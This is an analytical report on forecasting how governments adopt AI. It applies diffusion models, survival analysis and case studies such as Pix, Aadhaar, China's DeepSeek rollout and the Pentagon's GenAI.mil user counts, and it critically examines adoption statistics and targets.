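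The Reserve Bank of India did better by forecasting growth over a few years without estimating a ceiling. It forecast in its *Vision Documents* that UPI and an older instant transfer service, IMPS, would grow by an average of more than 100 per cent a year in the three years to 2021. UPI grew by 105 per cent a year between 2018–19 and 2021–22. For the period to 2025, the bank expected UPI to grow by 50 per cent a year, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Expects UPI To Grow At 50% CAGR, IMPS, NEFT At 20%*. It grew by 59 per cent a year from 2021–22 to 2024–25.

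Two good forecasts are not much evidence, and the bank was predicting the growth of a system it regulates. "More than 100 per cent" is also easier to get right than a single number. But the results suggest that a forecaster with only a short run of data should predict the next two or three years from recent growth, allowing for some slowing, and treat any fitted ceiling as a minimum.

### Setting the ceiling from outside

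Some researchers assume a ceiling instead of estimating it from the curve. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the size of the whole car fleet and estimates only the growth rate and the midpoint. That works if electric cars will eventually replace all the others. Nobody knows how many particle accelerators the world will want, so *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) draws four curves to 2050, each with a different assumed ceiling.

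The second approach suits AI in government better. The number of agencies, staff or cases sets an upper limit, but adoption may stop well short of it, as online use of Germany's identity card has so far. A forecaster can draw curves for several possible ceilings, give each ceiling a probability, and report the spread of results.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that logistic forecasts become reliable once adoption passes a third of the ceiling. They would trust it only when the ceiling is estimated from independent evidence. Otherwise, a forecaster who underestimates the ceiling may conclude too early that adoption has passed a third of it.

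### Growth rates from the OECD counts

The OECD's surveys of AI in government count how many member countries use it in each area. They provide two data points, which are enough to estimate a growth rate if the forecaster assumes an adoption ceiling of 100 per cent.

In public services, 22 of 33 countries used AI in the 2023 survey and 27 of 36 in the 2025 survey:

1. In 2023, users outnumbered non-users by 22 to 11, and ln(2) is 0.69.
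2. In 2025, they outnumbered them by 27 to 9, and ln(3) is 1.10.
3. The difference is 0.41 over two years, so r is about 0.20 a year.
4. At 90 per cent the ratio is 9 to 1, and ln(9) is 2.20. Getting there from 1.10 at 0.20 a year takes about 5.4 years.

On this calculation, adoption in public services would reach 90 per cent of countries around 2030. Adoption in internal processes rose from 23 of 33 countries to 31 of 36, which gives a growth rate of about 0.50. At that rate, it would pass 90 per cent within a year of the 2025 survey.

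These are weak forecasts. A curve with two free parameters passes through any two points, so nothing is left over to show how well it fits. Small changes in the counts also move the answer a long way:

| Public services | 2023 | 2025 | Growth rate r | Years after 2025 to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 22 of 33 | 27 of 36 | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| One fewer country in 2025 | 22 of 33 | 26 of 36 | 0.13 | 9.5 |
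| One more country in 2025 | 22 of 33 | 28 of 36 | 0.28 | 3.4 |
| Original 33 only, if all three newcomers use AI | 22 of 33 | 24 of 33 | 0.14 | 8.5 |
| Original 33 only, if no newcomer does | 22 of 33 | 27 of 33 | 0.41 | 1.7 |

The last two rows allow for the three countries that appear only in the later survey. Depending on their answers, the wait could be under two years or more than eight.

The assumed ceiling matters even more where adoption is low. In policymaking, adoption went from 11 of 33 countries to 13 of 36. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the growth rate is 0.06 and reaching 90 per cent would take another 45 years. With a ceiling of 40 per cent, policymaking would already have reached 90 per cent of its ceiling. Two surveys are not enough to tell which ceiling is right.

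All these figures also measure only reach. An OECD survey found that 64 per cent of member countries use generative AI somewhere in government, but without an earlier figure for comparison, a forecaster cannot calculate a growth rate or fit a curve.

### Agencies that have not adopted yet

Adoption curves describe totals, while survival analysis works with individual cases and properly accounts for those that are unfinished, or censored. Medical researchers developed it to study how long patients live. For government AI, the event is a tool moving from pilot to regular operation, and an agency still running its pilot is a censored case.

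The ten agencies in this table are invented.

| Agency (invented) | Months since pilot began | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Moved to regular operation |
| B | 8 | Still in pilot |
| C | 9 | Moved to regular operation |
| D | 12 | Still in pilot |
| E | 14 | Moved to regular operation |
| F | 18 | Still in pilot |
| G | 20 | Moved to regular operation |
| H, I, J | 24 | Still in pilot |

The average time to reach operation and the share of pilots that reach it are both misleading here. The four agencies that finished took about 12 months on average, but that figure leaves out slower agencies that have not finished. The 40 per cent completion rate counts Agency B as a failure after eight months, although Agency C took nine months to reach operation.

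Statisticians instead use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which considers only the agencies still being observed in a pilot just before each event:

1. At month 6, all ten agencies are in pilots and one moves to operation. The share still in pilots is 9/10, or 90 per cent.
2. At month 9, eight agencies remain, because A has finished and the record for B ends at month 8. One of the eight moves, so the share becomes 90 per cent × 7/8, or 79 per cent.
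3. At month 14, one of six moves, and the share falls to 66 per cent.
4. At month 20, one of four moves, and the share falls to 49 per cent.

By this estimate, 51 per cent of pilots reach operation within 20 months, so the typical wait is about 20 months rather than 12. Agency B still affects the estimate, because its eight months without moving into operation count at the first step. The rate at each step, like the rate in the Bass model, is the rate of adoption among those who have not yet adopted.

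The last step is based on only four agencies. If G had still been in its pilot at month 20, the estimate would be 34 per cent instead of 51. The table has no data after 24 months, so it cannot show whether H, I and J are slow or have stalled for good.

The method assumes that agencies with short records are otherwise like the rest. This assumption fails if newer pilots use better tools. It also fails if an agency cancels its pilot and the forecaster records it as censored, because the calculation then treats it as still able to adopt. The forecaster should instead keep a cancelled agency in the count as one that never reaches operation. If Agency D had cancelled at month 12, this would lower the share reaching operation within 20 months from 51 to 46 per cent.

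Forecasters cannot yet build such a table from the US inventory. Japan's move to standard local government systems comes closer, because the start date and the deadline are public and the systems that missed the deadline are censored cases.

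## State-led and market-led diffusion and how each misleads forecasters

A fitted curve shows how fast adoption grew but not what drove it. The cause matters because the figures for state-led and market-led adoption are wrong in different ways. Officials ordered to adopt a system have a reason to report that they did, and a firm selling one has a reason to count every sign-up as a user.

### The levers of each route

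Governments have four main ways to spread a technology:

- Mandates. The state requires a system, or withholds something people need until they use it. Nigeria blocked SIM cards that had no identity number linked to them. People who comply may do no more than the rule demands.
- Deadlines. A fixed date pushes much of the work into the last few months, as it did with Japan's local government cloud, so extending the earlier trend gives a forecast that is far too low.
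- Bundling. The state attaches the system to a benefit that people already want, as India did with cooking-gas subsidies and Italy did with emergency payments.
- Central purchasing. One body negotiates terms that many agencies can use, as Britain did with G-Cloud. This makes a tool easier to buy without giving anyone a reason to use it.

Markets have their own four:

- Price. Brazilian shops pay much less to accept Pix than to accept cards.
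- Convenience. Sweden already had payment cards when Swish spread, but sending money by phone was easier.
- Existing users. Safaricom could offer M-Pesa to about two-thirds of Kenya's phone customers from the first day.
- Staff who bring their own tools. An official can open a chatbot in a browser without asking anyone, so AI can spread through an agency that has bought none.

### Where the earlier systems fall

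The table runs from the most state-led system to the most market-led.

| System | What the state did | What firms did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government cloud, Japan | Passed a law, set a deadline and paid for the move | Supplied cloud services and engineers | 71% of systems on time |
| National Identification Number, Nigeria | Issued numbers and ordered SIM blocking | Phone companies enforced the order | About 12 to 13 years to reach half the population |
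| Aadhaar, India | Ran the database and linked it to benefits | Enrolled people for a fee | 3.6 years to reach half the population |
| Pix, Brazil | Ran the system and made large banks join | Offered it in their apps | 13 months to reach half of adults |
| UPI, India | Backed and regulated it | Banks and payment firms own the operator and run most of the apps | 555 million people by 2026 |
| BankID, Sweden | Accepted it for public services | Banks built and issued it | About 10 years to reach half the population |
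| M-Pesa, Kenya | Let it start with few rules | Safaricom built it and recruited agents | About 2 years to reach half of households |

The three largest systems, Aadhaar, Pix and UPI, fall between state-led and market-led diffusion. Each has a shared core that serves the whole country, while private firms deal with much of the public. The core spares each firm from building its own network, and the firms bring customers whom a ministry would struggle to reach. The government's own UPI app, BHIM, handled less than 1 per cent of UPI's payments at the end of 2025, which shows how much the firms contribute.

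The same mixture of public and private roles also appears among the failures. Mexico's central bank ran CoDi and banks offered it in their apps, while GOV.UK Verify relied on private companies to check people's identities. A public core with private apps may help a system grow very large, but we can't tell from seven or eight well-known cases how much it raises the chance of success. The BIS estimate for public ownership of payment systems is also too weak to answer that question.

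### China's targets and the rush to DeepSeek

China's leaders have promoted AI in government mainly through targets and political instructions. On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released its "AI Plus" policy. It sets a target for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

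These figures are of little use for forecasting AI in state services. The target does not specify what the 70 per cent is a share of. The council's list of smart devices includes cars, phones, computers and household appliances, so people replacing their phones could account for much of the progress. For public governance, the policy sets no numerical target, only the aim that AI's role should be "significantly enhanced" by 2027.

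Local governments had begun months earlier. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download and run. By 17 February, at least eight cities had announced that they were connecting it to their services, according to China Services Info. The Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, urged senior officials to "deeply study and master" such models, as reported in The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

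By early March, the Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, reports that among them Guiyang had deployed a telephone hotline, an emergency dispatch system and a chatbot for questions about city administration, and Beijing had an online adviser for people registering a business. Mainland China has about 360 provincial and prefecture-level governments, so 72 would be a fifth of them within two months of the model's release.

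ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter, is much more sceptical. It draws on a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone about "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek already installed. Ding says local governments and state firms usually deploy DeepSeek this way. Only one leading vendor had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. From April, enquiries dropped from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Vendors often announced a completed installation as soon as they had a deal, and did the adaptation work afterwards.

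Some buyers did not seem to know what they wanted. Leiphone describes a state-owned company in Guangdong that issued a 10,000-word tender for a machine costing up to 400,000 yuan. The table of what it wanted to buy had six lines and did not mention the type of chip.

This is evidence from salespeople about one product. The weak repeat sales suggest that the 72 governments were at very different stages, and that some had done little beyond making an announcement. They do not show that officials stopped using DeepSeek, because an office that is happy with its machine may not need another.

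The central government also seems to have been worried. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the state planning agency and issued in October, require agencies to avoid "digital formalism", including duplicate systems and "forced or ineffective usage". County governments should in principle use the models of the level above them instead of building their own. If they comply, the number of governments with their own AI model could fall while the number of officials using AI models rises.

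### GenAI.mil

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. The platform gives troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. It began with Google's Gemini, and the department announced on 31 August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, according to Fortune (2026).

State-led and market-led diffusion both contributed to GenAI.mil's growth. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that within two months all but one of the military services had made it their main AI platform, and that the Navy calls it mandated. But Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, credits habit, saying that staff already used such tools at home, so "we just put it in front of them".

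| Reported in 2026 | Figure | What officials said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | Unique users since launch |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | Users, who had sent 57 million prompts |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | Staff who "have used" the platform |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 23 September | 1.7 million | Staff who have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
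| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The February count is from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the May count is from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Michael's claim is in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), and the other June figure is from the Department of War (2026). The July figure is from Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). The September figures are from Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) and Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

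Michael's figure of 1.5 million daily users was almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the platform. Two weeks later the department described a slightly larger number as cumulative users, and in September another official put near-daily users at about 500,000. His claim about daily use was therefore about three times too high, unless use had fallen sharply over the summer.

The last two rows cannot both be right if they count the same thing, because a week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. The 1.7 million may have been out of date, since officials had been giving roughly that figure since July. The 2 million may also count something else, such as accounts. The difference matters for a forecast of weekly staff use, because in a workforce of 3 million, near-daily users make up 17 per cent and 2 million weekly users would make up 67 per cent.

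Harper reports a workforce of 3 million and Michael said 3.5 million, so the same 1.7 million users are either 57 or 49 per cent of staff. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, points out that Michael's own numbers put adoption at 43 per cent. The 1,775 per cent in the title is the rise from 80,000 users to 1.5 million. Michael said the 80,000 figure was from December 2025, while the official Harper quotes dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, 11 months earlier.

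European governments have published less data that forecasters can use. Iceland's chatbot figure is a rare exception, but it covers questions from the public, not use by staff.

### Public servants who bring their own tools

Many public servants use AI that their employer did not supply. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey that asked 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries about their own use of AI and whether their organisation had adopted it.

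| Place | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% |

In Britain the share who had used generative AI rose from 22 per cent in the researchers' 2023 survey to 55 per cent. Around 40 per cent of users in Britain, the EU and the United States used it weekly, and another 20 to 35 per cent used it daily. In South Africa 39 per cent used it weekly and half used it daily. Most users had therefore gone beyond a brief trial. ChatGPT was the most common tool. Respondents may not always know what their organisation has bought, but the gap is too wide for this to be the only explanation.

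Government staff may not use an AI tool even when it is free. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a control office in the health department of Brazil's Federal District. In 2023 its staff could open a free AI tool in a browser, but the unit was not using one to speed up its work. Productivity rose after the staff took a course on using AI within the office's legal rules. The comparison is with the year before, so other changes may also have contributed.

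### Near-free offers and the loss of a supplier

Vendors can combine market-led and state-led diffusion by offering very low prices through a central government buyer. In 2025 Google and other American companies agreed with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to supply AI tools to federal agencies at a discount. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency for the first year.

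At that price an agency can adopt a tool without deciding whether it is worth paying for, so its number of licences shows little about demand at the full price. The vendor still has costs, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, already worries about computing capacity and the cost of running models. An agency that has to pay those costs later may restrict use or choose a smaller model. India's ONDC lost retail orders as its incentives shrank, and use of AI tools could fall in the same way.

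Agencies can also lose a tool for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with it and stop using its software. Government Executive reported the order in April 2026, within a year of the $1 offer.

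The dispute is still in the courts. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

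### Errors in forecasts of state-led adoption

Forecasters often count announcements as use, as with the 72 Chinese governments, and they can make the same error with plans. For example, a list from the city of Xiamen, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives more than 100 potential AI uses with a contact for each, presumably so that companies could offer to build them.

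Forecasters can check whether people use a system by looking for something that happens only if they do, such as a renewed contract or a count of completed cases. On GenAI.mil, 1.3 million users sent 57 million prompts in more than five months, which is about 44 each, or roughly two a week. Some users joined late, so the weekly average understates how often people used it after joining. But if the heaviest users sent most of the prompts, the typical user sent fewer than the average.

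Targets can also shape the statistics. Officials may measure whatever is easiest to count, or the government may change the goal, as the EU did when it replaced a target for using digital ID with one for having access to it. A forecaster should look for a measure produced by someone other than the officials responsible for the target.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, scored close to zero. In 2026 the detector flagged an average of 7 per cent of the text in the Chinese sources and 5 per cent in the American ones. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant increase.

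The likely range was 2 to 12 per cent for China and 1 to 11 per cent for the United States. These ranges give no sign that China's instructions produced more AI writing than the American approach. The study is a small pilot with a grant from the detector's maker, and the detector's accuracy in Chinese has had little independent testing. The study also misses officials who use AI to search or summarise. But anyone can repeat it each month without the government's help, and a rise in one source's results would be a reason to look more closely at that source.

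Missed deadlines are common enough that a forecaster can count them. The table lists five targets from the systems described earlier.

| System | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | 600 million numbers by 2014 | Met (610 million by March 2014) |
| SPID, Italy | 10 million users by the end of 2017 | About 5.5 million two years later |
| GOV.UK Verify | 25 million users by 2020 | 3.6 million in March 2019 |
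| National Identification Number, Nigeria | 148 million people by mid-2024 | Missed, though enrolment had passed 100 million |
| Local government cloud, Japan | All systems by March 2026 | 70.9% |

Only one of the five governments met its target. Five such cases don't establish a base rate, but they are a reason to treat a target as an optimistic outcome rather than the expected one. A better check is to calculate what share of each earlier target the same ministry had reached by the due date. China's 2027 targets would need this check and a definition of the rate they refer to.

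An election can end a state-led programme, even after launch. Britain's Labour government began issuing national identity cards to the public in 2009. The coalition that took office in May 2010 abolished the scheme, and about 15,000 people's cards stopped being valid as identity documents. A curve of cards issued would have shown only growth before the abolition.

A forecaster can allow for a change of government by listing the elections due before the closing date and estimating the chance of a reversal. Suppose the government has a 50 per cent chance of losing, and its successor would have a 20 per cent chance of cancelling the system. The chance of cancellation is 10 per cent, so a 60 per cent forecast of reaching some threshold that ignored this risk should fall to 54 per cent. The 20 per cent estimate should be lower if a law protects the system or the opposition supports it. A new government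 may also keep the programme but change how it counts adoption, so the forecast question should name a fallback measure.

### Errors in forecasts of market-led adoption

Vendors tend to report the largest group that a product could reach. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". The Pentagon, announcing the same partnership, reported just over 1 million users; 3 million was the number of people eligible. A forecaster using a vendor's figure should look for the customer's own count and check whether the figure covers people who are eligible, registered or active.

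Early users also differ from later ones. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and say their respondents are probably more interested in technology than other public servants. About 29 per cent were under 30, the age group most likely to use generative AI.

One check is to reweight the survey results to match the real workforce. The survey gives the share of each age group that had used generative AI. The workforce in this example is invented.

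| Age | Have used generative AI | Share of an older workforce (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 77% | 10% |
| 30–40 | 68% | 25% |
| 41–50 | 65% | 25% |
| 51–60 | 59% | 30% |
| Over 60 | 56% | 10% |

Multiplying the columns and adding the results gives 64 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the survey, so age explains little of the likely bias. Gallup, which had a better sample, found that 43 per cent of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, while 70 per cent of the American respondents here had used generative AI by March 2025. The questions differ, but use was growing, so Gallup's later figure should have been higher. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered the survey, which reweighting by age cannot correct.

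Much of this use never enters official processes. More than 70 per cent of the generative AI users in the survey wrote emails with it, and working directly with the public was among the least common uses. Drafting emails faster does not change how an agency decides claims, and the agency's records may not show that AI was involved. Staff surveys are therefore reasonable evidence for forecasting weekly staff use but poor evidence for forecasting the share of cases that AI handles. To forecast that share, a forecaster should start from organisational adoption, which was 19 per cent in the EU, not 65, and then look for a contract, an approved procedure or a link to the case-management system.

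The sudden loss of a supplier will not show up in any trend beforehand, but a forecaster can check how much of the total depends on one company and whether agencies could switch. The 2025 US inventory names Claude in 25 of its 3,611 uses, or 0.7 per cent, so losing it would barely change the government-wide count. But one entry can cover thousands of staff, and most of the 25 came from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, where the effect could be much larger. GenAI.mil is less exposed because it offers models from several companies. If one company dropped out, users could move to another's model without a new login, and the platform's user count might hardly change.

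## How AI differs from earlier government systems

Forecasters who use the adoption histories of digital ID, payments or cloud have to adjust them where AI is different. Some differences affect how quickly an agency can launch a tool, and others affect how quickly people use it afterwards. AI can be faster than earlier systems on one and slower on the other, so forecasters should estimate the two separately.

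| Difference from earlier systems | Time to launch | Use after launch |
|---|---|---|
| No enrolment, and it runs on existing devices | Shorter | Little change |
| Weaker network effects | Little change | Less risk of an early stall, but slower growth later |
| It improves during the pilot | Longer if the agency restarts | Faster |
| Each use needs its own testing | Longer for each new use | Slower spread from one use to the next |
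| Errors can deny someone a benefit | Longer | Slower, with some risk of cancellation |
| It depends on existing identity and data systems | Shorter where they work, longer where they don't | The same |

### No enrolment and no new devices

India had to record the fingerprints and irises of more than a billion people to build Aadhaar, its digital ID system. An AI tool for officials needs little more than an account, and one for the public can run on phones that people already own. Indian farmers already get AI advice on crops, pests and weather through basic smartphones, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). AI News reports that Amul, India's largest dairy cooperative, also lets farmers call its assistant from a landline.

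A forecaster can therefore leave out most of the enrolment stage. But Aadhaar's authentications reached their halfway mark about six years after enrolment did, and skipping enrolment does not shorten that delay.

Indian farm services also reach far more farmers than use them. Kisan Sarathi, a government service that puts farmers in touch with human experts, had 29.5 million registered farmers by June 2026, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). It had handled 1.92 million queries since July 2021, or about one for every 15 registered farmers. Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot, was answering just over 8,000 queries a day in December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. At that rate, it would take about 48 years to answer one question from each of 140 million farmers, the number given for a newer national service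 in the title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*.

### Weaker network effects

Many AI tools are useful to an agency whether or not others have them, so they are less likely than mobile money to fail because too few others have adopted them. But once they start to spread, existing users also do less to attract new ones.

The Bass model can show how these two effects combine. Setting F(t) to one half and solving for t gives:

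years to half of eventual adopters = ln(2 + q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q)

As before, p is the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. The values below are invented.

| p | q | Years to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

Halving q adds about four years, but tripling p, to reflect that the tool is useful from the first day, more than offsets that delay. Weaker network effects therefore do not necessarily make AI adoption slower overall. It is safer to adjust the shape of the forecast curve so that it starts rising earlier and climbs less steeply than the curve for Pix. Agencies still copy one another, so q will not be zero.

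### Improvement during the pilot

Agencies could plan earlier systems over several years and expect the technology to stay much the same. Brookings points out that a newer AI system may make a pilot outdated before the agency can expand it.

Government budgeting and approval processes make it harder to keep up with changes in AI. US agencies begin preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so money spent at the end of that year pays for something the agency described about two and a half years earlier. Asking the public for feedback on a tool can also require approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months. Security approval covers a system as it was on a particular date, and a major change typically requires another assessment.

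Better models should increase the number of cases a tool can handle, and so the maximum level of adoption. They help less if the agency itself limits adoption. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI's economic effect could be much larger even if models stopped improving, because organisations take time to adopt it (reported by Voice&Data). Forecasters can also put less weight on old failures, since a pilot that officials abandoned in 2024 because of poor answers is weak evidence about a tool they would buy now.

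### Testing for each use

A payment system can process the purchase of a loaf of bread and a month's rent in the same way. But an AI tool that summarises letters well may still misread medical evidence, so the agency has to test it again before using it for that work.

In *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, Kapoor and Lall (2026) argue that an agency's work on data access, language and voice support, training and safety rules can carry over to its next AI tool, but its work on knowledge of the field, users' needs and the measure of success cannot. Both researchers work for the EkStep Foundation or one of its initiatives. The foundation is an Indian non-profit that has made much of the case for spreading AI faster.

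This difference should slow the spread of AI from one use to the next, though less so for a general chatbot, which an agency can approve once for thousands of staff. The delay may also be shorter in practice than the rules imply. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses that US agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Agencies can evidently deploy AI before completing the required paperwork, unless someone enforces the rules.

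### Errors that cost someone a benefit

An official can trace each step of a database query that gives an odd result, but Brookings notes that when an AI system suggests refusing a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or reproduce, which complicates audits. Scandals can also end programmes. Brookings cites failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious hardship, and says the Dutch one contributed to the fall of the government.

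Aadhaar is a reason not to lower the forecast too far, because it shows that harm to the public does not reliably slow a state-led system. Its failed fingerprint checks also deprived people of food and wages, but authentications kept growing because the government required them and the people harmed had little power to stop it. The forecast should be lowered most for decisions that nobody reviews, where one scandal could bring back human checks, and only slightly for weekly staff use.

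### The systems AI depends on

Some AI tools can work alone, but others need data on who a person is and what the state already holds about them. Larson, Pande and Chatterjee, in *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, argue that AI has not spread widely in public services because agencies keep their data and procedures separate and governments fund pilots without shared components. The three are consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which advises governments on such projects. But the OECD has also listed poor data sharing and outdated IT systems among the obstacles governments face.

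Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is a precondition for adopting AI tools of this kind, as well as a historical comparison for them. A forecaster should give separate estimates for countries with and without a working data exchange system, because an average would describe neither group well. AI could eventually make this infrastructure easier to build, for example if coding tools eased the kind of engineer shortage that delayed Japan's move to the cloud.

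### The case for faster spread

Nandan Nilekani makes the best-known version of the optimistic argument. In a February 2026 talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026), he described three launches of an AI service that advises farmers. The first, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, took nine months. Ethiopia's took three months, and Amul's, for dairy farmers, took three weeks.

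He concluded that experience of building such systems can greatly shorten the next project. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) lists what the later projects reused, including software components, rules for handling data, records of what had gone wrong, and training methods. The AI model was the smaller part of the work in Maharashtra. Thirty organisations had to agree on matters such as where the data would come from, and the team had to catch errors such as wrong dosage advice.

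The 100 Diffusion Pathways by 2030 initiative aims to repeat this elsewhere. A "pathway" is a record of one deployment, with a step-by-step guide and a set of tools that another organisation can use. The founders include Anthropic, the Gates Foundation, Google's foundation, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya. The target is a number of documented pathways, each complete enough for someone else to start from, and it can be fully met without any set number of people using the results.

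### What the Amul sequence measures

The three-week figure is doubtful. According to IANS's *India can lead world in AI diffusion for public good*, Nilekani dated the idea to a meeting with the prime minister on 8 January 2026, and officials met Amul the same day. The launch was on 11 February, 34 days later. The three weeks may run from the start of technical work. If so, they are not comparable with the nine months in Maharashtra, which included getting the institutions to agree.

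EkStep's note also describes the Amul launch as "97% faster" than Maharashtra's. Three weeks is about 92 per cent less than nine months, and 34 days is about 88 per cent less. That is still a large reduction, but shared experience was only one of its causes:

- Amul had five decades of records and an app that more than a million people had already downloaded.
- India had issued 356.8 million identity numbers for farm animals by November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. They let farmers and vets look up an animal's vaccinations and treatment.
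- The prime minister's office had asked for the service.
- Amul is a cooperative that advises its own members. It did not have to change how a ministry decides anything.

An agency with poor records and no deadline from the top should not expect the same reduction. The sequence also has only three cases. People who promote the method chose them, and all three launched. A proper reference class would include any projects that used the same materials but stalled.

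The larger problem is that all three figures measure only the time to launch. If a tool needs four years after launch before half of the eligible people use it regularly, cutting the time to launch from nine months to one shortens the total time to reach that level of use from 57 months to 49, or by 14 per cent. The saving would matter more where use is compulsory and begins at once, as with Japan's local government systems.

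Figures for use of MahaVISTAAR, the Maharashtra service, vary widely. Nilekani said that 2.5 million farmers had downloaded the app. A month later EkStep wrote that more than 3 million of the state's 16 million farmers "now use it". AppGoblin's *MahaVISTAAR-AI* (2026), an outside estimate from about the same time, gives 2.8 million installations but only about 220,000 monthly active users. In June, *AI Farmer* (Pawar, 2026) reported that downloads were only just passing one million.

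EkStep's user figure probably counts downloads. If AppGoblin is roughly right, about 8 per cent of installations, equal to 1.4 per cent of the state's farmers, were active ten months after the launch in May 2025. This evidence is weak because AppGoblin does not have the operator's own data. For Amul, EkStep's figure of 3.6 million farmers is the cooperative's whole membership, not the number who have asked the assistant a question.

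People act on AI advice when it reaches them easily. In 2025 the Indian government texted an AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers, and between 31 and 52 per cent of those surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation. FarmerChat, a separate AI assistant, has a million users, and Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports that about 60 per cent of active users followed its advice, according to an outside evaluation. Neither figure covers people who ignored the service, and IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers* (2026) reports that the Indian government had not comprehensively assessed AI's effects on farming. Still, the text messages required no app or registration, so a forecaster could reasonably expect faster adoption of services that work this way.

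### Generative AI compared with PCs and the internet

Surveys of American adults aged 18 to 64 provide stronger evidence that people adopted AI quickly. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) copied the wording of old government surveys about computers to compare answers across decades. They counted years from each technology's first mass-market product. The St. Louis Fed's shorter account of the research, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gives the starting dates as August 1981 for the IBM PC, April 1995 for the commercial internet and November 2022 for ChatGPT.

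In 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, 27 per cent of workers used generative AI in their job, compared with 25 per cent who used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the release of the IBM PC. An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that generative AI had been adopted as fast as PCs at work, and faster than PCs or the internet overall. The latest version, published in 2026, concludes that adoption at work was also faster than for PCs, and raises its estimate of the share of adults using generative AI in late 2024 from nearly 40 per cent to 45 per cent.

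The researchers' quarterly series, in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), continued to rise, from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It passed 50 per cent in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Generative AI spread faster than PCs did, but its speed was well within the range of successful digital public infrastructure, slower than Pix and faster than Aadhaar.

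Bick and colleagues suggest that low cost explains much of the speed of AI adoption. PCs were expensive, while anyone can use ChatGPT for free and without technical skill. They also give this as one reason individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have officially. An agency adopting AI is in the same position as a firm, because it has to sign contracts and connect old software.

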